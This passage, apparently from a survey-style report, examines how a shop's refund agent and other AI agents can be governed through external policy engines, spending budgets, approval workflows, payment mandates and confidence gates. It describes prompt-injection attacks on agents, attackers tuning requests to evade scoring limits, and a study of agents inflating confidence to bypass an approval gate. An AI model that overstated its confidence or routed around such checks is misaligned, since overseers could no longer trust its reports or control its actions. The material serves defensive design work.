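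The organisers would randomly assign reviewers to one of three arrangements: a plain prompt for every action, a full account of the consequences for every action, or that same account for only the actions flagged under the limits. An automatic check would judge the same requests, so that the organisers could fill in a table like the one above for each arrangement. The most important question would be whether well-equipped reviewers catch the requests that the check misses, since 6 out of 116 is too few to settle that. Besides dangerous commands, the planted requests should include false statements to customers, invented quotations and wrong doses, because those are the errors that damage trust.

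A large company could run such a trial. It would need roughly 120 planted requests in each arrangement to distinguish a catch rate of 15 per cent from one of 30 per cent. If one request in 500 is planted, each arrangement requires 60,000 approvals, or 500 hours of review at thirty seconds each. The shop, which handles 1,200 approvals a day, would need 50 days per arrangement. It would also have to tell its staff that it plants requests and promise not to use the results against them, since Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use in performance reviews.

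If reviewers who saw the full conversation caught 80 per cent of the misleading emails, the shop would have good reason to let the refund agent write in its own words and have an employee approve each message. If they caught 15 per cent, the shop should limit the agent to fixed messages.

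## Can the limits be written as rules and enforced outside the agent?

Limiting the refund agent to fixed messages only helps if it can't send anything else, and an instruction in its prompt can't ensure that. Checks inside the agent's own program can also fail if the agent can write and run code, since it could write code that bypasses them. Telling the agent to consult a policy engine isn't enough either if it can skip that step.

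A limit holds when the agent can act only through the system that enforces it. In the shop, the gateway keeps the payment system's password from the agent and pays only after the policy engine has allowed the request. The shop also has to decide what happens if the policy engine crashes. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends blocking all actions until the engine is working again, so customers would have to wait for their refunds.

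### What access control misses

Access control limits which tools each agent may use, so an agent with no email tool can't email anybody. But these permissions usually don't depend on what the agent did earlier. Suppose an agent that prepares reports is allowed to read the customer database and email suppliers. Each action is harmless alone, but an email sent after the agent has read the database could contain customers' addresses, and access control would still allow it. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent needs both for its job.

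Access control also usually does not check the details of a request. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* gives the example of a tool that sets how many copies of a program are running. Setting the number to zero takes the program offline, so an agent with permission to use the tool can make a routine adjustment or cause an outage. Similarly, permission to issue refunds covers both $5 and $5,000.

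Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, measured what more detailed rules add. In their system, built at Google, a language model writes a policy for each task from the user's request, normally before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, which can refer to what the agent has already done and found. If a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent her money last week, the agent must first list her transactions, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in last week's transactions.

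The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent, and asked whether any sequence of permitted actions would achieve the attacker's goal.

| Test | Attacks stopped by a list of permitted tools | Attacks stopped by Sapien's rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: short tasks, 949 attacks, four models | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon: long tasks, 212 attacks, one model | 32% | 65% |

Tool lists did much worse on the long tasks because the researchers chose attacks that misuse tools the task itself needs. Sapien's rules had little effect on useful work. On AgentDojo, agents completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than with no policy. The rules slowed the agents down, increasing the average time for a long task from 548 seconds to 679.

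### Turning rules into a score

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes a general form for such rules. Each policy is a function of the agent's identity, its execution path, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation, including relevant facts about other agents. It returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. Access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 or 1. The same inputs must produce the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

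A rule against leaks could use sensitivity levels from 0 to 5, which the company assigns to its data. When an agent proposes an email to an outsider, the policy computes a score by dividing the highest level the agent has read by 5. An agent that has read only public material scores 0, and one that has read up to level 3 scores 0.6. The engine can store the highest level so far and update it after each action, so it doesn't have to reread the whole path.

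The engine then combines the scores from all the policies:

v = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × …

Here p1, p2 and so on are the separate probabilities, and v is the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Based on v, a decision rule determines whether the engine lets the action pass, pauses it so that a person can approve it or the agent can correct course, or blocks it and ends the task.

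Suppose the refund agent proposes to pay $480 for a returned coat. One policy gives a 0.02 probability that the refund breaks the shop's rule on returned goods, and another gives a 0.05 probability that it breaks the rule on repeated claims. The combined score is v = 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069. If the shop lets actions pass below 0.06, asks an employee between 0.06 and 0.5, and blocks anything higher, this refund goes to an employee, even though each policy's score is below 0.06.

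The formula assumes that the violations are independent. If both policies are reacting to the same fact, such as a newly opened account, the true probability could be as low as 0.05, and if the two violations never occur together, it is 0.07. The difference hardly matters with two policies. But if twenty policies each return 0.05, the formula gives 0.64 and the shop would block the refund, even though the true figure could still be 0.05 if all twenty are reacting to the new account. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* itself warns that many low scores can add up to block an action that no single policy would block, and recommends first running new policies without enforcement to see what they would have stopped.

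The scores also need to be accurate. A score of 0.05 should mean that five in every 100 such refunds break the rule, and a shop can check this only against past cases that people have reviewed. The paper reports no experiments, and its reference implementation treats scores as a sign of severity because the data to calibrate them don't exist yet. But most practical rules return only 0 or 1. The formula then reduces to blocking any action that breaks a rule, and independence no longer matters.

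Other designs combine rules without probabilities, and the method they use affects what happens when somebody adds a rule. The controller in *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest result from the applicable rules, so a new rule can only tighten the limits. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, an action goes ahead if any of the agent's policies permits it. This makes it easy to add a temporary emergency policy, but if the shop forgot to remove one with a $5,000 ceiling, its ordinary $500 ceiling would have no effect.

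### Four refunds of $480

Suppose someone takes over a customer's account and claims $480 on each of four orders. Every claim is below the $500 ceiling, so a policy engine that checks them separately pays out $1,920. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, describe the same failure in an office-supplies agent that makes three $90 purchases. Each is below a $100 limit, but together they exceed a daily limit of $250. Making the single-purchase check more accurate wouldn't help, because no single purchase breaks the daily limit. The engine needs another rule that checks the running total:

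```
when the agent asks to refund AMOUNT on ORDER to CUSTOMER:

    if AMOUNT is more than $500:
        send the request to an employee

    else if AMOUNT is more than CUSTOMER paid for ORDER,
            minus earlier refunds on ORDER:
        refuse

    else if CUSTOMER's refunds in the last 30 days
            plus AMOUNT come to more than $1,000:
        send the request to an employee

    else:
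        add AMOUNT to CUSTOMER's 30-day total
        pay the refund and record it
```

The first two refunds bring the total to $960. The third would bring it to $1,440, so it goes to an employee, and so does the fourth. A lower budget would stop the thief sooner but would also delay refunds for a larger number of honest customers.

The engine has to check the total and add to it in a single step. Otherwise, two $480 requests that arrive together when the total is $480 could both pass the check, and the shop would pay both. *AESP* prevents this by reserving the amount as part of the check. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) sent 256 simultaneous transfers against a budget with room for 50. Cedar, an existing policy engine, let through about 81 in a set-up where each request came with the running total but that total could still change before payment. Peng's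 system, which protects the total until the transfer is complete, allowed exactly 50.

The total must also be counted for the right person or account. Kurady and colleagues point out that a thief with several identities can avoid a limit applied to each one separately. The shop could also count refunds by payment card or delivery address, though people who share a house might then use up one another's refund budget.

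A budget can limit the number of actions as well as the amount of money. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, sent 500 individually valid financial requests to two engines with the same scoring rules. The engine without a memory approved all 500. The one that took history into account let only two go ahead without a person, began escalating after three and refused everything after 11. The test shows that the limit works, but not that it is set at a sensible level. The refund agent makes 400 legitimate refunds a day, and a limit like this applied to the whole agent would stop it within minutes.

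Fernandez found a version of this problem in an early design. Frequent harmless activity in one setting raised an agent's risk score in others, so the engine refused legitimate requests. A later version counts each combination of agent, type of action and resource separately. If the shop treated each customer's account as a separate resource, 400 refunds to 400 customers would not raise an alarm, but repeated refunds to one customer would. Ten agents working on the same account could still take two actions each, or 20 in all, so the shop should also keep one total per customer across all its agents.

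A budget can also stop useful work, because it limits spending without distinguishing wasteful requests from important ones. In a test of *APEX* (2026), a system through which agents pay for online services, a spending policy cut total spending by 27.3 per cent, or $150. Only 52.8 per cent of requests succeeded, because the system blocked those that were over budget, as it was designed to.

When one agent passes work to another, the second should not get a larger budget than the first has left. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes this limit in a set of rules that also covers tools, data and approvals. The researchers' system intervened in 94.8 per cent of the events that violated policy, while agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. The researchers judged violations by their own framework rather than a public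 benchmark, so the figures mainly show that software can apply these rules together.

### Approvals that can't outlive their reasons

Rules also decide which actions wait for a person. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, sorts actions by impact and reversibility. An agent takes low-risk, reversible actions alone, notifies an operator of medium-risk ones, and waits for approval of any that are high-risk or irreversible. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also takes account of where the agent is working:

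| Action | Development system | Staging system (a final rehearsal) | Live system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person decides whether to adopt it |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with a notice to staff | Needs approval |
| Delete | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Circuit breakers can stop an agent that keeps taking permitted actions that do no good. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* considers such loops the most likely harm in practice because they require no attacker. If a database has failed, for instance, an agent might repeatedly restart a program that depends on it and make matters worse. The paper's circuit breakers respond to repeated failed repairs, repeated refusals by the policy engine, and a change that doesn't improve the problem it was meant to fix. In the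 shop, a breaker could switch off the refund tool after five refusals in ten minutes, since those refusals might be the first sign that somebody has hijacked the agent.

The gateway in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* ties each short-lived approval to a single action with a hash, a short code it computes from the tool's name and the exact details of the request. If the agent changes a payment from $480 to $4,800 after approval, the hash no longer matches and the gateway blocks the payment.

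Even an exact, unexpired approval can be out of date. Bhadane and colleagues describe an insurance agent that may approve claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their controller records the facts behind each approval, cancels the permission to pay if any of them changes, and checks again just before payment.

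They tested the controller on 42 scripted cases, in which 23 actions should not have gone ahead once all the facts were known. A system that checked each action only once let 15 of them take effect, and the controller let through one. But the number of proposed actions sent to a person rose from 5 to 14, out of 43. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and compared the controller with a system that could not recheck actions. A simpler system that compared the amount with the $5,000 limit just before payment would also have caught the $7,200 claim. The test therefore shows that rechecking works as designed and can create more work for reviewers, but it does not show that rechecking requires this particular controller.

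Rechecking can also waste a reviewer's time. If an employee takes ten minutes to approve a $480 refund and other refunds use up the budget in that time, the recheck will reject the refund she approved. In Peng's tests, every approval that faced such competition failed the recheck. None failed when the system reserved the money while the reviewer decided, but somewhat less unrelated work got through when the system was busy.

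### Payment limits that someone else enforces

The shop writes its own rules and runs its own policy engine, so a mistyped limit or a security breach could defeat both. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google developed for agents that shop on a user's behalf, has other companies do part of the checking. According to AP2's introduction, ordinary payment systems are designed for a person clicking "buy" on a trusted website. A merchant that deals with an agent therefore needs other proof of what the customer authorised.

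That proof is a mandate, a digitally signed statement of what the agent may buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has one type for the purchase and another for the payment. If the user is present, she sees the final basket and signs "closed" mandates for exactly that purchase. If she isn't, she signs "open" mandates in advance, which set constraints and name the agent's cryptographic key. She might allow one pair of walking boots for up to $200 until Friday. The agent later chooses a pair for $180 and signs the closed mandates itself. The merchant checks the purchase against her constraints. The credential provider, which supplies her payment details, checks the payment, and in some cases the card network does too. They must all run these checks with ordinary code rather than a language model.

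If an attacker takes over the agent and tries to spend $900, the credential provider should refuse, even if every safeguard on the user's side has failed. This doesn't require the advance licensing that supporters of outside permission would want, but a company other than the deployer enforces the limit on each transaction.

The split-refund problem can return here. An agent could take the same $200 mandate to two merchants, and each would see a valid purchase. AP2 forbids an agent to try again unless it has received a rejection for its previous attempt, but a hijacked agent might ignore that rule. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, therefore lists a stricter requirement that one open mandate may cover several purchases only if its terms allow reuse and the total stays within every cumulative limit. Someone who sees all the payments, such as the credential provider,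 has to track that total. *AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority between agents, has the same gap. Its signed tokens can set a spending ceiling, such as 50 cents, but AIP leaves tracking the spending to the software that runs the agents.

Signatures also can't show that the agent chose well. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested an earlier version of AP2 with malicious instructions, points out that the protocol doesn't guarantee the information behind a mandate. A merchant could hide text on its website that makes the agent prefer its poor-quality boots. The boots would satisfy every constraint at $180, and the mandates would be valid.

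The shop could apply the same idea to its refund agent, although that agent sends money rather than spending it on purchases. If the shop's payment processor can cap refunds at $500 each and $40,000 a day, those caps would still hold if somebody entered a $5,000 limit in the shop's own policy engine.

### Where rules run out

Rules work well when the danger is visible in the request. In tests of *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions before they run, written rules alone missed 5.4 per cent of dangerous actions on one benchmark and 6.4 per cent on another. They also blocked just over 2 per cent of harmless ones. At that rate, the rules would block about 26 harmless actions out of 1,200 a day at the shop.

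It is hard to write a good rule for a vague request. If a user tells an agent to "handle my inbox", almost any email could be part of the job, so Sapien would write a very permissive policy. If she says "reply to Bob" and an attacker has also written to her as Bob, the policy permits a reply to either. Even when a request is precise, a model can lose details when it turns the request into rules. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), the system accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, mostly because the model had dropped a stated limit on the amount or the resource. None of the drafts led to a completed unsafe action, but a shop would still do better to have a person enter the $500 ceiling than have a model copy it from a policy document.

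Some combinations of authorised decisions are hard to foresee. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that requires a senior decision on any application with three or more exceptions to its guidelines. An application arrives with four exceptions. One program decides that two conflicting addresses are the same building, another treats a loss as a duplicate, and a third judges a difference in floor area too small to matter. Each program has the authority to make its decision. But only one exception remains when the engine counts them, so nobody senior sees the application. The insurer could have the engine count the exceptions in the original documents, but only if somebody realises that these decisions can interact.

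An attacker can also learn the rules. Fernandez showed that someone who knows the scoring formula can keep every request within its limits, so the engine never refuses any of them. The thief in the earlier example could take $960 a month from the account indefinitely.

The most serious gap for credibility-sensitive work is that ordinary code can't judge what a statement means, or decide whether a summary is fair. More than 80 per cent of the attacks that got past Sapien's rules depended on meaning, usually because the agent put harmful content into a file or message it was allowed to write. One attacker aimed to change a rejection into a "strong hire" in a summary of job interviews. Tiffany and colleagues may overstate how many of these attacks would succeed, because they assumed that the attacker could fool any language model asked to check such text.

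A rule enforced outside the agent can check some facts. It can require any warranty date in an email to match the date on record, which would catch the false expiry notice. A newspaper could require every quotation to appear word for word in a transcript, and that would probably have caught the invented quotations at Ars Technica. Neither rule would catch a true statement that misleads. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurance file lists a $180,000 loss as under investigation. A summary keeps the exact figure but leaves out the investigation, so an underwriter may approve an application she should have questioned.

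Rules don't have to settle unclear cases if they can detect them, because the engine can then send those cases to a person. A rule can detect, for example, that two customers share a name. But a misleading email usually looks like any other email, so to be safe the engine would have to escalate every message that the agent writes in its own words.

Suppose fixed messages are enough for 340 of the shop's 400 daily emails. Checking the other 60 at two minutes each takes an employee two hours a day, which costs $50 at $25 an hour. If customers' questions are so varied that all 400 emails need the agent's own words, checking them takes more than 13 hours and costs about $333. Customers also have to wait for the check, and AWS recommends a time limit after which the case goes to another reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For the shop, the default could be a fixed message saying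 that an employee will reply tomorrow, but a clinic might have no safe default for a patient who needs a dose tonight.

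## Can an agent's own confidence decide when it must ask?

The shop's rules can't distinguish a misleading email from an honest one, so an employee has to check every email that the agent writes in its own words. She would have less to read if the agent could pick out the doubtful ones. In the simplest design, the agent states a probability that each draft is correct, and a gate outside the agent compares it with a threshold of 0.9. The gate sends drafts that score 0.9 or higher and holds the rest for the employee.

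The right threshold depends on what a mistake costs. Let p be the true chance that the email is correct, c the cost of a check and L the cost of a wrong email. If the employee would catch every error, sending the email unchecked is cheaper when

(1 − p) × L < c

Two minutes of her time cost about 83 cents. If a wrong email costs the shop $8.33 on average, the confidence threshold is 0.9, and if it costs $83, the threshold is 0.99. A clinic that pays $20 to check a dose and would lose $1 million over a wrong one needs a threshold of 0.99998. It would take well over 100,000 past cases to find out whether an agent is right that often when it reports 0.99998, so the clinic can't sensibly rely on the agent's confidence in cases like this.

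### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the emails it marks 0.9 are correct. But as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a calibrated agent's confidence can still be useless for deciding which emails need review. Suppose 85 per cent of the agent's emails are correct and it marks every one 0.85. If emails marked below a threshold go to an employee, she reviews all of them at a threshold of 0.9 and none at 0.8.

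The agent therefore also has to give good emails higher confidence scores than bad ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared gap between the stated number and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. An email marked 0.9 scores 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong. Suppose the true chance is 0.8. The expected scores are then:

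- for a report of 0.8: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16
- for a report of 0.9: 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17

A report r has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The first term doesn't depend on r, and the second is smallest when r equals p. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if, as here, only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

### When overstating pays

Honesty can stop being the best policy if the agent also gains from acting alone. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent with this payoff:

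V = wC × S(r, p) + wA × q(r) × R

Here r is the confidence the agent reports and p is its true chance of success, which the agent knows and its overseer doesn't. S(r, p) is the accuracy score, which is −(r − p)² under the Brier score, omitting the term that doesn't depend on r. The gate approves a report r with probability q(r), and the agent gets the task reward R, between 0 and 1, only if the gate approves. The weight on accuracy is wC, and the weight on acting alone is wA.

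Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and the agent's true chance is 0.8. If the agent reports 0.8, the gate blocks it from acting alone and V is 0. If it reports 0.9, it loses 0.01 × wC in accuracy but gains wA × R. When R is 1, the agent comes out ahead by overstating even if accuracy has 99 times the weight of acting alone. Larger overstatements lose more accuracy, such as 0.16 × wC when the true chance is 0.5. But if the two weights are equal and R is 1, the agent gains by reporting 0.9 however low its true chance is.

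A gradual gate doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the probability of approval equals the report, so that q(r) = r. Then

V = −wC × (r − p)² + wA × r × R

and V is highest when its slope, −2wC × (r − p) + wA × R, is zero. That gives

r = p + wA × R / (2wC)

up to the maximum of 1. If wC is 1, wA × R is 0.2 and the true chance is 0.8, the best report is 0.9. Close to the truth, a small overstatement costs almost nothing because the penalty is squared, while the chance of approval rises at a steady rate. This gate also screens badly, since it approves an action with a 0.3 chance of success at least 30 per cent of the time.

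A deployer who knows the weights can compensate by raising a sharp threshold. Lovén and colleagues would set it at 0.9 plus the square root of wA × R / wC to let through only emails with a true chance of 0.9 or more. If that ratio is 0.0025, the threshold is 0.95. An agent then gains by reporting 0.95 for an email with a true chance of 0.92, but not for one with a true chance of 0.88. Some of the reports are false, but only emails at 0.9 or above go out. The correction fails once the ratio exceeds 0.01, because even a threshold of 1 would then admit some emails below 0.9. It also assumes that every task carries the same reward.

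Overstatement takes time to detect. According to a bound in the same paper, about 600 checked cases are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.1 with at most a 5 per cent chance of either a false alarm or a miss. For an overstatement of 0.05, the number rises to about 2,400. At 60 free-form emails a day, the shop would need 40 days to reach that number, with an employee checking every email.

### The trilemma

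Lovén and colleagues prove that no policy for such an agent can maximize helpfulness, calibration and autonomy at once. Maximum helpfulness means always choosing the action with the highest task reward. Maximum calibration means every report equals the action's true chance of success. Full autonomy means the gate approves everything.

The theorem requires a strictly proper accuracy score and some tasks on which even the most rewarding action has a true chance below the approval threshold. For a gradual gate, the threshold is the lowest report that wins approval at least half the time. With a sharp threshold, any two of the three can be at their maximum, which gives three kinds of behaviour:

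| What the agent gives up | Name in the paper | What the refund agent might do with a 0.8 email |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Ask-permission | Mark it 0.8 and wait for the employee |
| Calibration | Autonomous sycophant | Mark it 0.9 and send it |
| Helpfulness | Conservative refusal | Send a vaguer message that is almost certainly correct |

The last row also requires a safe enough alternative for every task.

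On a difficult task, helpfulness determines the agent's action and calibration determines the confidence it reports. That confidence falls below the threshold, so the gate will probably refuse. This holds regardless of the weights. The theorem nearly restates the purpose of a threshold, since an honest agent that has to ask when unsure will sometimes ask. Conditional autonomy gives up full autonomy on purpose, so a deployer should be content with the first row. The payoff is more worrying than the impossibility, because training an agent on that payoff can push it from the first row to the second.

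Calibration here applies to each report, which is stricter than the usual definition. Under the usual definition, an agent whose emails are correct 92 per cent of the time could mark all of them 0.92 and stay calibrated. Every email, including the bad ones, would then clear the 0.9 threshold. A deployer who audits calibration should therefore also check whether the emails that turn out to be wrong received low confidence scores.

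### The 540 configurations

To test the theory, Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, 100 tasks (40 arithmetic, 30 factual and 30 programming), and it produced 16,000 answers. For each task, software scored several answers with a version of V, using whether each answer was right, and selected the one with the highest score. The researchers tested 540 configurations, varying the number of answers to choose from (1 to 32), the weight on autonomy (0 to 4 times the weight on accuracy), the threshold (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9) and the random seed.

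The researchers could not use the model's stated confidence because, in an earlier run, it was 1.0 for 93 per cent of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, whether or not the answers were right. They instead averaged the probabilities the model had assigned to each piece of text it wrote.

All five predictions held, and they held again with two other small models. In the table, d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and z is the distance from no effect measured in standard errors.

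| Prediction | Qwen-2.5-7B | gemma2:9b | yi:9b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding autonomy worsens the Brier score | d = 1.10 | d = 0.76 | d = 1.06 |
| Overstatement grows with the weight on autonomy | z = 3.76 | z = 2.76 | z = 2.71 |
| Reports bunch just above the threshold | z = 30.2 | z = 26.4 | z = 14.9 |
| Overstatement is greater on tasks below the threshold | d = 5.35 | d = 6.37 | d = 3.84 |
| With no reward for autonomy, selection improves the Brier score | d = 1.31 | d = 1.09 | d = 2.10 |

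Selecting from 32 answers with the highest weight on autonomy made Qwen's Brier score 41 per cent worse than selecting with no weight on autonomy. On difficult tasks with a threshold of 0.7, 65.8 per cent of confidence reports fell between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6 per cent without selection.

The largest effect, the difference between difficult and easy tasks, is the weakest evidence for the theory. It was even larger when the software picked answers at random (d = 6.47), so it mostly comes from the model already being overconfident on difficult tasks. The other effects disappeared under random selection, as expected if the payoff causes them.

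But the experiment involved no training. Software that selects answers by V will naturally pick those that score well on V, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic on real model output. It remains untested whether an agent learns to overstate when a developer trains it on V.

### Commitment and role separation

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies that keep helpfulness and calibration but give up some autonomy. Under commitment, the deployer decides in advance which actions the agent may take in which situations. The agent acts alone only if the action is on that list and its true chance meets the threshold. It hands everything else to a trusted person or a more capable system.

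A policy engine can enforce the list. The proof also assumes that something forces the agent to report honestly, which is harder to ensure when only the agent knows the true chance. And it assumes that the delegate performs the task as well as anyone could, a standard that an employee who approves dangerous requests as readily as Anthropic's testers did doesn't meet.

Under role separation, a separate component, the critic, supplies the confidence score that the gate uses to approve or refuse actions. The critic is trained only for accuracy and gets no reward for approvals, so it does best by reporting its true estimate. The gate drops any action it refuses unless the deployer adds someone to take it over.

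The critic needs as much information as the agent has about each action's chance of success, and its small errors matter more than you would expect from its calibration score. Halving its typical error cuts the calibration loss by three quarters, but cuts the share of actions it wrongly lets through by only about half.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a related kind of training. After its main answer, the model writes a second output about whether it broke instructions or cheated on a test. Developers reward this output only for honesty, so an admission never counts against the model. A confession reports misconduct rather than a chance of success, but this training also separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the main answer. A deployer can also separate acting from judging completely by having a different model judge the agent's actions.

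### Do developers train agents this way?

Most published training methods don't use this payoff. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning scored only whether the answer was right, and *RL-ARC* (October 2026) still calls that a standard choice. Such training doesn't score the accuracy of the model's confidence, so the trilemma doesn't apply to it, as Lovén and colleagues acknowledge. They say the same of training on human preferences.

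*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that a model that isn't penalized for wrong answers has an incentive to guess when it is unsure. People who rate answers also tend to prefer confident ones. A model can therefore become overconfident even if it is never rewarded for acting alone.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that developers can train for calibration if they leave out the gate. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If an answer has a 0.8 chance of being correct, reporting 0.8 confidence earns 0.64 on average, while reporting 0.9 earns 0.63. The researchers prove that this reward favours answers that are both accurate and calibrated. In their tests, it improved calibration, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Brier penalty's maximum of 1 matters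 because, with an unlimited penalty, a model could do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence.

The problem would return if a developer also rewarded such a model for finishing tasks without asking. Lovén and colleagues think the field is heading that way, but they name no deployed model trained on their payoff. A deployer could also recreate the incentive without training. If the shop tries ten versions of the agent's instructions and keeps the one under which the agent sends the employee the fewest emails, it is selecting for high confidence reports, much as the software in the experiment did.

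### How well stated confidence matches success

Agents are overconfident in every recent measurement cited here, often by a wide margin. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks. A second copy of the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score from always stating the actual rate |
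|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

The last column is calculated from the success rates. A forecaster who ignored the work and gave the same number every time would have beaten all three models.

Asking the second copy to look for bugs first made it less overconfident. It gave at least a 70 per cent chance of success to 45 per cent of failed tasks, down from 72 per cent, but the cost per task more than doubled. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a statistical correction worked even better, cutting the average gap between confidence and success rate to 0.01. But this kind of correction doesn't change the ranking of tasks by confidence, which was little better than guessing.

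Overconfidence also leads to bad decisions about when to act. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered models a series of nine programming contracts that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half of them. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 barely changed. Sonnet's stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate, so a gate based on stated confidence would have missed most of what the model had learned.

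These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may judge themselves better. Barkan and colleagues found that newer Claude models did so on single-step tasks, but they found no such trend among the GPT or Llama models they tested. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on difficult tasks, which suggests some useful self-knowledge but doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments.

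### Confidence during a task and at the end

It makes a large difference when an agent is asked how confident it is. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on long research tasks and asked for their confidence at every step. Halfway through, average confidence was 77 per cent, while the eventual success rate was 31 per cent. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, was no higher than 0.60. By the end, average confidence had fallen to 65 per cent, still far too high, but AUROC had risen to 0.85.

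Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to agents changing direction. On one set of web-research tasks, the agents abandoned a line of search in about 87 per cent of runs, so their earlier confidence was about an approach they had since dropped.

Their average rates give a rough idea of how a 0.9 threshold would perform. Out of 1,000 tasks, about 620 fail. Halfway through each task, the gate would stop around 930 of them. At the end, it would stop about 535, including 471 of the failures. It would let the other 465 through, and about 149 of those, or nearly a third, would be wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

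The shop can wait for the agent's final confidence figure because sending the email is the agent's last action, but waiting is unsafe when an agent might delete a database partway through its task. Midway confidence was more informative on programming tasks (AUROC between about 0.66 and 0.78), possibly because commands leave lasting changes and agents switch approaches less often.

An agent's confidence in each action also isn't enough to work out its chance of completing the task. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent with two steps, each of which succeeds half the time. The task succeeds half the time if both steps need the same coin flip to land heads, but never if one needs heads and the other needs tails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25 per cent in either case. By the same reasoning, ten actions that each have a 95 per cent chance of success could all succeed anywhere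 from 50 to 95 per cent of the time.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small agent by rewarding confidence that matched the eventual outcome. This made the agent's early confidence reports useful without lowering its success rate. However, the agent learned which tasks it tended to fail, not which attempts were going wrong. A refund agent trained this way might recognise that warranty questions are difficult without noticing that a particular email gives the wrong date.

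### What the shop can do with the number

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that stated confidence can help rank cases but isn't a probability until somebody corrects it against real outcomes. If the shop's employee has time to check only 20 of the 60 free-form emails, she can check the 20 with the lowest stated confidence. To correct the confidence scores, she could check a random 200 of the emails marked 0.95. If 160 are correct, the gate should treat 0.95 as 0.8 and hold those emails back. She would have to repeat this check whenever the model changes. The shop should also not reward the agent for getting past the gate.

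Someone also has to decide what counts as correct. Kaddour and colleagues used programming tasks because tests can show whether the code works. But an email can state only true facts and still mislead, and two employees may disagree about whether it does. If the shop scores such emails as correct, a perfectly calibrated agent will assign them a confidence of 0.95, and the gate will let them go out without review.

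An agent's confidence score is safest when used only to add checks. If the score is low, an email that the rules would have let through can go to the employee for review. But a high score should never release an action that the rules reserve for a person, because the agent produces the score itself. A customer's message with hidden instructions to pay $5,000 could just as easily contain an instruction to report a confidence of 0.99.

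## Can a separate model judge what the rules leave open?

A second model that gains nothing from finishing the task might judge a doubtful action better than the agent itself, and unlike a written rule, it can consider what a request means. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer coding agents in which such a model handles most of the approvals programmers used to give by hand. Claude Code's auto mode is the better documented of the two.

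### Which actions reach the check

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that sorts actions into three tiers and sends only those in the third to a separate model, which Anthropic calls a classifier.

The first tier covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading files or searching text, plus anything the user has chosen to always allow. According to Anthropic, nearly all the standing rules users had written for shell commands by June 2026 were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

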